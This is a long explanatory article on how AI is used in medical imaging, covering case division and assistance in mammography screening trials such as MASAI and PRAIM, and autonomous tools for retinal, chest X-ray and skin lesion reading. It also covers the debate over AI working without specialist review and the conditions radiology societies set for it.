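Under case division, a rule sends some cases to the AI alone or to fewer readers, and the rest to full specialist reading. Under assistance, the specialist still reads every case, with the AI's marks or scores on the screen, so the number of readings stays the same.

Triage, as in the pneumothorax example, changes only the order of reading. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a simulation in which reordering cut the average wait for a report on a pneumothorax from 80 minutes to 36. But the longest waits could increase, because a film that the software wrongly fails to flag keeps moving down the queue.

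A programme loses much less by going from two readers to one than by going from one to none, because dropping the only reader loses everything that person would have found. A second reader finds about 0.44 additional cancers per 1,000 women, according to a meta-analysis cited in the first report on a Swedish trial described below.

Headline figures do not always make clear which step a proposal involves. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian proposal, tested on 30,724 past examinations, to send only high-risk scans for a second reading. It would reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. But a programme that keeps one of its two readers for every examination can cut readings by at most half. Unless the 70% refers only to second readings, no human would read many women's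 images.

### The proposal to separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued in an editorial in the journal *Radiology* that AI and radiologists should have separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their three models:

- AI first: the AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
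- Doctor first: the radiologist interprets the images, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Case allocation: the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

Case allocation is the only one of the three models that divides cases between the AI and the radiologist. In the AI-first and doctor-first models, a radiologist still interprets every scan, and the AI takes over work before or after that. Rajpurkar and Topol expect hospitals to mix the models. A trauma centre, for example, might use the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when teaching trainees.

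The argument for dividing cases starts from the disappointing results of AI assistance. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to the AI and sometimes discount its correct findings, which fits the experiments described earlier. However, the poor results of assistance do not show that dividing cases works, and Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes. In their example, the AI would clear normal scans with no radiologist involved, which goes further than the trials described below.

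### What case allocation assumes

Allocation works only if the AI's score can pick out the easy cases. The first report on MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, suggests it can. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues counted the cancers radiologists found at each level of the AI's ten-point risk score.

| AI's score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
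|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

However, the table includes only cancers that somebody found, so it omits any that the AI scored low and the radiologist also missed. In earlier studies of the same AI version, which Lång and colleagues cite, the top score group contained 87–90% of the cancers found at screening, but only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. A low score is therefore strong evidence that a radiologist will find nothing, but weaker evidence that there is no cancer.

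Allocation is also safer if the AI and the radiologist make different mistakes, because the remaining reader can then catch what the AI missed. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that their errors overlap only partly, because people get tired or distracted, while AI is prone to errors when images are unfamiliar or context is missing. Radiologists also have information that the AI lacks. Among the women in MASAI with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of the 440 recalls (requests to return for further tests) were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. But the AI and the radiologist look at the same image, and a cancer hidden by dense tissue is hard for both to detect. If the radiologist sees the low score before reading the image, automation bias can increase the overlap.

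The last assumption is that specialists read the remaining cases at least as well as before. Dividing the cases changes how common disease is in each group. In MASAI, radiologists found a cancer in one of 14 women with a score of 10, compared with about one in 5,000 of those with scores of 1 to 7. The more a reader expects cancer, the more films they are likely to call suspicious, which catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. To use this effect, Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores so that they would be more suspicious of high-risk films and less suspicious of low-risk ones.

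False alarms occurred in 1.5% of women in each group, so there was no sign that the radiologists became too suspicious. The greater danger is that readers will miss cancers among the low-risk films, where they may see thousands of normal ones before a cancer. Detection figures don't include missed cancers, so the trial also needed a count of the cancers that appeared later.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial ran at four screening sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After each woman's mammogram, software randomly assigned her either to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. The women and the staff who took the images did not know which group each woman was in, but the radiologists did. Each radiologist rolled a die before a session to decide which group's films to read.

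In the AI group, one radiologist read the films with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display the AI's marks on suspicious areas after reading the film without the marks. They were told to recall the 1% of women at highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the AI failed to produce a score, the film got the standard reading.

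The first results, published in 2023, covered about 80,000 women and were mainly a safety check. The investigators could have stopped the trial if single reading had reduced detection to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group (6.1 per 1,000) and 203 in the other (5.1 per 1,000), and the AI group required 44% fewer readings. The difference in detection fell just short of statistical significance.

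Two later papers reported the results for all the women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covered detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) covered interval cancers, the trial's main outcome.

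| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Only 7.2% of the women in the AI group had a score of 10 and so got two readers. Radiologists still found 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, with only seven more false alarms.

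Interval cancers are the best test of whether single reading missed cancers. Their rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the interval's upper limit was an 18% increase, so the AI-supported method passed. But the result does not show that interval cancers fell. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, a news report, overstates the result by saying that the method reduces later diagnoses by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant, though the panel still supports AI-supported reading.

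Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). The next screening round might have caught some of the other 65 or so, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so, although the AI group had no increase in the low-grade type most likely to be harmless. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the next screening round should find fewer in the AI group.

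MASAI also tested several changes at once. The AI group had fewer second readings, but its radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks and were told to recall the women at highest risk. The marks may have helped them find the extra cancers, while having fewer second readings may have made them miss a few. Separating the two effects would take a third group, in which two radiologists read every film with the AI's help. A programme with enough radiologists might prefer that arrangement, but MASAI cannot show how many more cancers it would find.

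The two-reader group may also have been easier to beat than it would be elsewhere. In this part of Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment, so the two readings are not independent. All the reading took place at one unit, with one AI version, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

### PRAIM and the radiologists' choice

PRAIM was much larger and took place in routine German screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women whose films were read by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every film, so PRAIM tested AI assistance rather than dividing cases between the AI and the radiologists. The software tagged more than half of the films "normal". It also had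 a "safety net", which warned radiologists when they passed a film that the AI had rated highly suspicious.

Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each film, so the study was not randomised, and they could already see the "normal" tag in the worklist when they chose. Some read the normal-tagged films in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult films. This in effect sent the easier films to the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis plan. They gave more weight to films that could equally well have ended up in either group, based on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal.

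| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment raises the advantage in detection from about 8% to 17.6%, and turns a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The correction is reasonable, and Eisemann and colleagues checked it with simulations and several other methods, but it can only account for what the study recorded. If a radiologist switched software because a particular film looked worrying, the tag would not fully capture that. PRAIM therefore provides weaker evidence than MASAI of how many extra cancers AI finds, even though it included four times as many women. Some of the PRAIM researchers also work for Vara, which makes the software.

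PRAIM is more useful for showing how the mistakes of AI and radiologists differ. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 safety-net warnings, and 204 of these women turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other reader might have caught some of them. Radiologists, in turn, found 20 cancers among the 154,891 films in the AI group that the software had tagged normal. They recalled 1,905 of these women, or about 95 for each cancer found, compared with about seven in the AI group as a whole. Close reading of the normal-tagged films therefore found few cancers and led to many unnecessary recalls, which is an argument for spending less time on them. As in MASAI, though, the count of 20 excludes any cancers that nobody found.

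### Other trials and programmes

In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI replaced one reader for every woman, whatever her score. One radiologist with the AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates a combined result for this trial, MASAI and a Korean study, but advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions.

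A rule can also depend on disagreement instead of the score alone. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation by Ng and colleagues in which a second radiologist read a film only if the AI and the first radiologist disagreed. This cut second readings by up to 87% while maintaining performance. The rule does not help when the AI and the first radiologist both miss a cancer, because the film then gets no second reading.

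The British evidence concerns Google's mammography AI. In 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reported a test on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. When the AI replaced the second reader in a simulation, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold because the new data differed from the old.

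Some breast screening programmes already use AI. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women after AI was introduced, while reading work fell by a third, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. These figures compare screening before and after the change, so other changes may have contributed. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the United Kingdom.

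### How many cancers are in the low-risk pile?

If a programme screens 10,000 women and gives the 7,000 with the lowest scores one reader and the other 3,000 two, it needs 13,000 readings instead of 20,000, a reduction of 35%. The reduction in hours is smaller because low-risk films are quicker to read. Radiologists in PRAIM averaged 39 seconds on a film tagged normal and 67 seconds on others. At those speeds, total reading time falls by 29%, from 263 hours to 188.

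The cost depends on how many of the 7,000 women have cancer, and on how much a second reader would have helped them:

cancers lost = cancers among the 7,000 × (share two readers find − share one reader finds)

Suppose 70 of the 10,000 women have cancer, close to the total in MASAI's two-reader group once interval cancers are included. At the meta-analysis figure of 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, a second reader would raise the share found by about 6 percentage points. If the programme chose the 7,000 women at random, 49 of them would have cancer, and it would miss about three cancers that a second reader would have found. A useful score would leave far fewer cancers among the 7,000, but those may be unusually hard to see, and a second reader may therefore make more difference.

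| Cancers among the 7,000 | Lost if a second reader adds 6 points | Lost if a second reader adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 4 |

MASAI suggests the true number is near the top of the table. At the detection rate in its low-risk group, radiologists would find one or two cancers among the 7,000. If 55% of interval cancers score below 10, as in the earlier studies, those would add at most eight or nine. The second reader could not have found all of them, because only about 20–30% of interval cancers look highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram.

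If the 7,000 films include ten cancers and a second reader raises the detection rate by 6 percentage points, reading them all would take 76 hours and find 0.6 more cancers, or more than 120 hours for each one. Most programmes short of radiologists could find a better use for that time. If the gain is 20 points, each additional cancer takes 38 hours to find, and the decision is much less clear.

A programme cannot easily check which row it is in. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a retrospective study by Balta and colleagues of almost the same rule, with one reader for scores of 1 to 7. Single reading missed none of the cancers found at screening and reduced the workload by 32.6%. However, such a test leaves out any cancer that the original two readers missed. If a second radiologist re-read a random 1,000 of the low-risk films, the chance of finding even one missed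 cancer would be less than 10%, because there are only 0.6 to find among 7,000 films. The programme has to link its scores to a cancer registry and count the interval cancers among women who had one reader, which takes at least two years.

### Who should own the dividing rule

The screening programme or hospital should control the rule for dividing cases, and breast radiologists should have the final say on its clinical content. The developer can supply the scores and explain how they behave, but it should not decide which women get one reader, because it can use every reading saved to advertise its product. Choosing the cut-off, like choosing the threshold, means weighing missed cancers against specialists' time.

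Radiologists should not each set their own rule for dividing cases. In PRAIM, radiologists divided the films between two kinds of software according to the AI's tag, and the researchers only found out from user feedback. Nobody had chosen that division or assessed its effect on patients. A programme can avoid this by building the rule into the worklist, so that each film automatically gets the right number of readers.

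The rule also has to cover more than the score. Radiologists should decide whether a woman who reports a lump gets a second reader regardless of her score, and when a lone reader can ask for a colleague's opinion. They should also decide who may read alone. MASAI allowed this only for radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a field study in Denmark and Kenya in which some radiologists imagined sending normal films to junior colleagues and abnormal ones to senior colleagues. MASAI's choice is safer for single reading because nobody checks the low-risk film afterwards. IT staff also need a default for films without a score, which should be two readers.

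Someone must also monitor the rule once it is in use. PRAIM's software received ten updates during the study, three of which changed the AI models. An update that shifts the scores can change how many women get a single reader, even if the rule stays the same. A data scientist can detect this by tracking the share of films at each score, which the British researchers' experience suggests programmes will need to do. Radiologists can then decide whether to move the cut-off. Rajpurkar and Topol also propose independent certification of AI systems, because judging how a tool fits into clinical work goes beyond the FDA's usual role.

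### Countries with one reader

In Korea and the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. MASAI's 44% reduction in readings does not apply there, because it came almost entirely from eliminating second readings.

Hospitals that now use one reader could still adopt the method used in MASAI's AI group, but they would do roughly 15% more work, because that group needed about 1.15 readings per woman, including consensus meetings. They would probably find more cancers, since the AI group outperformed two radiologists without AI. But MASAI did not compare the method with a single reader. Hernström and colleagues also describe the Swedish recall rate as low by international standards, and radiologists who already recall many more women might respond differently to the AI's marks.

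The Korean study AI-STREAM provides evidence that AI helps a reader working alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that readers detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. This gives countries where only one person reads each mammogram a reason to consider AI support, though it doesn't reduce the number of readings.

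The films in the pneumothorax example also have one reader each. The hospital could use the software's score to choose some films for a second reading, but it can reduce the number of readings only by leaving some films unread. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested leaving images unread in practice, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both studies.

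## Outputs that no specialist reviews

A few products on the market go further than the screening trials and deliver results that no specialist has seen. They analyze retinal photographs, plain chest X-rays and pictures of moles, and each operates within limits that people set.

### What counts as autonomous

An autonomous output is an AI result that affects a patient's care without a specialist having reviewed it. Whether an output is autonomous depends on how the hospital uses it, so the same product's outputs can be autonomous in one hospital and not in another.

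Suppose software reports a chest film as normal at nine, the ward doctor sends the patient home at ten, and a radiologist re-reads the film in an audit a month later. The output was autonomous because the audit, though it may protect later patients, came too late to affect the decision to send this one home. If the hospital had held the report until the radiologist had checked it, it would have been a reviewed output.

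In the second case, a nurse photographs a patient's retinas and the software reports a negative result to the family doctor. This output is also autonomous, even though a physician is present and may sign something, because a family doctor who cannot grade a retinal photograph cannot review the result.

In the third case, a radiologist copies the software's 8 mm measurement of a lung nodule into the report without checking the measurement. That makes it an autonomous output, even though a specialist signed the report. This may well be the most common kind of autonomous output. It also has the fewest safeguards, because the developer sold the product as an assistant and nobody planned for unreviewed use.

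Triage is better treated as assistance, because a radiologist still reads the film. Taken literally, though, the definition also covers triage, since a film the AI doesn't flag waits longer before anyone looks at it.

Software can also be autonomous within limits. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to inject. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the software can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help, according to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times by the physician Rajiva Gupta. A clinician has approved the range of doses, but not each dose the patient injects.

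### LumineticsCore and diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness. Patients need regular checks because treatment works best before symptoms appear, but many are never checked. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* attributes this to a shortage of ophthalmologists, physicians who do not refer patients, and patients who do not attend.

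LumineticsCore, first sold as IDx-DR, brings retinal screening to the primary care clinic. A trained member of staff photographs both retinas and uploads the images. If the image quality is good enough, the software returns one of two results: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or screen again in 12 months (Retinal Physician). *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* explains that the result goes straight into the health record without review by a remote reader.

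FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* for the original 2018 authorisation restricts the tool to one camera model and to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. It also warns that patients should not rely on the tool to detect any other disease.

The main evidence is a trial of 900 people in primary care, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. An independent reading centre set the reference standard using wider photographs and scans of the retina's layers, which are stronger evidence than the images the software used. Sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, but the confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure may be below the target. Specificity was 90.7%, and the software could give a result for 96.1% of participants.

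In the trial, 23.8% of participants had the disease. Among 1,000 such patients with usable photographs, the tool would correctly refer about 208, refer another 71 who do not have the disease, and miss 30 who do. About one in 24 patients with a negative result would have disease that needs attention. These patients are told to return in 12 months, which limits the harm if they do.

Eye specialists still help decide which patients the tool may screen, and they examine the patients it refers and those whose photographs it cannot read. Nobody in the clinic can check a negative result, so any audit of the negatives needs an outside grader.

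The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats this figure without checking it. The FDA cleared a later version in June 2022, according to Innolitics (2022), which publishes a database of FDA decisions. The maker has since tested a version with a cheaper handheld camera at eight primary care sites. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that this camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. The new camera needed its own study because changing the camera changes the images the software receives.

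### ChestLink and normal chest films

ChestLink does the opposite of the pneumothorax software. It identifies films that it can classify as normal with high confidence, reports them as normal and removes them from the radiologist's list. All other films go to a radiologist as before. The Lithuanian company Oxipit developed ChestLink, and the Swedish imaging company Sectra now owns it.

A tool used to classify films as normal has to rule out everything a radiologist would look for, so software that detects only pneumothorax could not do this job. Besides missed pneumothoraces, its unflagged films would include an unknown number with tumours, pneumonia or broken ribs, which it was not built to find.

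Three groups have tested ChestLink on past films. Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, used films from four Danish hospitals, and three chest radiologists supplied the correct answers. (The abstract does not name the product, but AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, does.) A Finnish team used primary care films and re-read them by consensus, according to a 2022 Oxipit press release, *ChestLink Autonomous AI Application Misses No Critical Findings In Real-World Clinical Test*. A British team compared the software with existing reports, which a language program had sorted into normal and abnormal, according to AuntMinnie's summary of their conference presentation, *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*.

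| Test | All films | Films the software would clear | Abnormal films among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,529 | 130 (8.5%) | 10 |
| Finland | 9,579 | 1,701 (18%) | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 82,761 | 9,821 (12%) | 426, of which 15 clinically significant |

Developers usually quote sensitivity, the share of abnormal films that the software keeps on the radiologists' list. In Denmark, this was 1,090 of 1,100, or 99.1%. But the share of cleared films that are abnormal matters more to a patient whose film is cleared, and that was 10 of 130, or 7.7%. The two figures differ so much because the software cleared few films and 72% of the films in this sample were abnormal.

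Most of those errors were probably minor. Only one of the ten was among the 617 films the panel called critical. The nine misses in Finland were slightly enlarged hearts, faint shadows and a small collection of fluid, and none was a pneumothorax.

The Danish radiologists' own reports did much worse than the software, mentioning an abnormality in 72.3% of the abnormal films and 93.5% of the critical ones. This comparison is unfair to the radiologists because, as the Cambridge study found, reports leave out much that is visible on the film. But such omissions are a less convincing explanation for the gap in critical findings.

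The work the software saves depends mainly on what share of films are normal. Plesner and colleagues put the saving at 7.8% of all films, counting only those correctly cleared. Among outpatients it was 11.6%, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*. Hughes (2026) claims in *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop* that ChestLink clears 40% to 80% of cases at the sites that use it, but cites no source. A site that screens healthy workers might approach such figures, but an ordinary hospital can't because far fewer than 80% of its films are normal.

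The threshold also affects how many abnormal films would go unread. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* reports a Dutch test of AI on 1,670 films. At a cautious setting, the software marked 314 films as normal, and 254 of them were. At the vendor's recommended setting, it marked 753 as normal, and only 442 were. Some of the other 311 will have shown only trivial changes, but a hospital would want to know how many before its specialists stopped reading the films marked normal.

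*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of this kind of software and concludes that it is ready for clinical practice. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Only two of the studies were prospective, and the review rates five, including the Danish one, at high risk of bias. The only large study under real conditions, Vasilev's own from Moscow, reports no false alarms among 315,201 normal films. Only one other study in the review came close to zero false alarms, and it missed a third of the abnormal films.

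Under ChestLink, radiologists still read roughly nine films in ten, decide which films the software may receive, and re-read a sample of those it clears. Plesner and colleagues suggested a prospective trial as the next step, in which radiologists review every cleared film. That would essentially be a silent trial, and any hospital could run one before it lets the software clear films without a radiologist's review.

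### DERM and skin lesions

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses moles and other skin lesions that a doctor suspects are cancerous. Staff photograph the lesion through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. The software then classifies the lesion as a type of skin cancer, a precancerous change or benign. Where a clinic uses DERM autonomously, patients with benign results can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the photograph. Suspicious lesions go to a dermatologist, as do lesions the tool does not accept, such as those under a nail.

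In 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, recommended DERM for three years of use while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE therefore probably did not consider the existing evidence sufficient. DERM also holds a European certificate in Class III, the highest risk class for medical devices.

The specialist's role is similar to that in eye screening, but errors do more harm. A patient with early retinopathy usually has time for another test next year. A missed melanoma can spread within months, and a patient told that the mole is benign has less reason to come back. Specialists using DERM therefore need to follow up a sample of the discharged patients as well as review their images.

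### The case for leaving the specialist out

The most prominent recent case for autonomy is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026. In it, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and his father, the investor Vinod Khosla, argue that AI alone will probably give better care than physicians, even those who use AI, in five tasks: gathering information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some real workflows by 2030.

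The argument holds only if AI alone does at least as well as a specialist who uses it. Emanuel and his co-authors rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people and AI improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. In one study they cite, GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using the same model, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

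Some of the other comparisons are less persuasive. ChatGPT o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet (Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026)). Few doctors work under those restrictions. Most of the evidence also comes from written or simulated cases, as the article acknowledges.

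A randomised trial of insulin dosing is a better guide to what autonomy might achieve, because it involved real patients. Those who used a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The task was narrow, and the AI could measure the effect of each dose and detect a wrong one from the next blood sugar reading, whereas reading a chest film provides no such feedback.

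The *JAMA* article makes an exception for radiology. It argues that AI and radiologists work best together in that field, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. The article therefore doesn't support using AI on chest films that no radiologist reads. The Danish results are better support for that practice, as is the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that one AI outperformed most of the radiologists who used it.

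Leaving outputs unreviewed also makes sense only if review would introduce errors or take up time. The experiments described earlier show that reviewers can follow wrong advice and discard good advice. According to the same research, people, especially experts, tend to overrule algorithms even when they know the algorithm is more accurate. At two minutes a film, radiologists would need 327 hours to read the 9,821 films in the British test of ChestLink, or about 22 hours for each of the 15 significant findings. Most departments have a backlog where those hours would do more good, though that depends on what the 15 findings were.

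The argument that specialist review causes delay is much stronger in eye screening. Review would mean sending the pictures away or sending the patient to an appointment that many patients never keep, so the realistic alternative to an unreviewed result is often no examination. For those patients, a tool that finds 87% of the disease is a large improvement, even if an ophthalmologist would have found more.

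Finally, someone must be able to detect the tool's failures and answer for them. This is the weakest part of the case. Regulation and liability still assume a supervising human, though the maker of LumineticsCore, unusually, accepts liability by contract. Detection is a more basic problem, because hospitals usually monitor a tool by comparing its outputs with radiologists' reports, and no radiologist reports on the films the tool clears.

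Physicians' replies have focused on the evidence. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points out that improving a measurable step of care does not guarantee better outcomes for patients. His example is a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, where AI improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. The trial shows that scores on diagnostic cases are a poor substitute for patient outcomes, but it does not refute the case for AI alone, because it tested AI as an assistant.

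John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. This does not answer the *JAMA* article, because a task can be better left to software even if it is only part of medicine. His stronger objection is that most patients in practice fail to give a language model the information it needs, according to research he cites in TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four years.

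Other physicians accept more of the argument. The oncologist Vinay Prasad finds it plausible and doubts that comforting a patient always requires an oncologist. Robert Wachter, whose book the article tries to rebut, agrees that human involvement sometimes makes the result worse, TecnoAndroid reports. But he expects doctors to keep the tasks that nobody lists in a job description, much as doormen kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived.

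Two of the four authors would profit from autonomous care. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Curai still employs a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. Khosla Ventures' follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, argues instead for experiments in which AI has control, which is easier to support than the forecast. Physicians have a stake too. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that no respondent to a survey by Sermo, a network for doctors, wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. The survey measured doctors' preferences and doesn't establish whether they are right.

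### What an unreviewed result can miss

Most objections to autonomy concern what lies outside the test, so a good test result does not answer them.

An ophthalmologist who examines a diabetic patient's retina may also notice signs of glaucoma or a tumour, but LumineticsCore reports only on retinopathy. The FDA's warning makes this clear to the clinic, but a patient who hears "negative" after an eye test may reasonably assume their eyes are healthy and skip the next visit to an optician. DERM has a similar limitation, since a dermatologist can look at the rest of the skin and sometimes finds a cancer that nobody had asked about. The clinic can reduce this harm by telling patients exactly what the test covered, but it still loses the findings a specialist would have made by chance.

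A change in patient population is also more dangerous when the software works autonomously. In the review by Vasilev and colleagues, the software's average sensitivity was 99.9% in the general population and 96.2% in hospital patients, while specificity fell from 100% to 70%. Radiologists who read every film will eventually notice that the software performs worse at a new clinic, but if they see only the films it kept, they can't check the ones it removed.

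Rare diseases are hard to test for. If the 1,100 abnormal films in the Danish study had included two cases of a rare disease and the software had missed both, its overall sensitivity would have fallen by only 0.2 percentage points. Even if the software had correctly kept ten out of ten cases on the list, its true sensitivity for that disease could be as low as 74%. No feasible trial can remove this uncertainty for every rare disease. Radiologists miss rare diseases too, but a radiologist who sees something strange can ask a colleague. The software clears the film unless its confidence happens to drop.

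Removing the radiologist's review also removes the patient's context from the reading. A radiologist who reads "coughing blood for three weeks" on the request may recommend a CT scan even if the film looks clear. An automatic "normal" is correct about the same film but less useful to the patient. The hospital can partly address this by always sending films to a radiologist when the request mentions certain symptoms. Radiologists should choose those symptoms, because they know which ones make a normal film misleading.

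Context matters even more when the output is a treatment. In Blaze Media's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (2026), an internist objects that patients differ in many ways that no pathway covers. He also complains that none of the studies in the *JAMA* article was a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial. A diagnosis has no obvious placebo, but trials with hard outcomes are possible, and he is right to insist on them.

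### What the radiology societies require

In 2020, after an FDA workshop, the ACR and the RSNA wrote to the agency to oppose autonomous AI in radiology. They thought software that could safely replace a radiologist was "a long way off" and wanted the FDA to wait until supervised tools had been proven (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). Their main concerns were that scanners and protocols vary and that there was no way to ensure the software would keep performing well.

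Even then, they favoured one kind of autonomous tool, software that would search scans for undiagnosed chronic conditions, such as osteoporosis or a fatty liver, and send the results directly to the patient's doctors. It adds findings that would otherwise get lost, so patients are no worse off than before if it misses one. False alarms would still cause unnecessary tests.

Four years later both bodies joined the Canadian, European and Australasian societies in a more permissive position. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, define autonomous AI as AI that makes diagnostic decisions without direct human oversight. They accept it under conditions:

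- The tool must meet stringent performance standards, and hospitals should not assume that figures from the regulator or the vendor will hold locally.
- Robust continuous monitoring must be in place before the tool goes live.
- Staff must learn how the tool fails and have a simple way to switch it off.
- The tool's actions must be easy to identify and trace afterwards.
- The hospital needs a procedure for correcting failures, so that the same one does not happen twice.

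They also suggest checking whether each film resembles the training data, or comparing the tool's output with a second model's, because an audit finds errors only after patients have received wrong results. A film that fails either check could go to a radiologist. These checks are the best available protection against errors involving rare diseases and new scanners, though two models can make the same mistake.

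When the societies wrote the monitoring condition, it nearly ruled out autonomous tools. Brady and colleagues state in the same document that complete systems for continuous monitoring are not yet mature and would cost most institutions too much to build. Vendors now sell monitoring services, so the condition is easier to meet, but under these rules a hospital that cannot monitor an autonomous tool should not use it.

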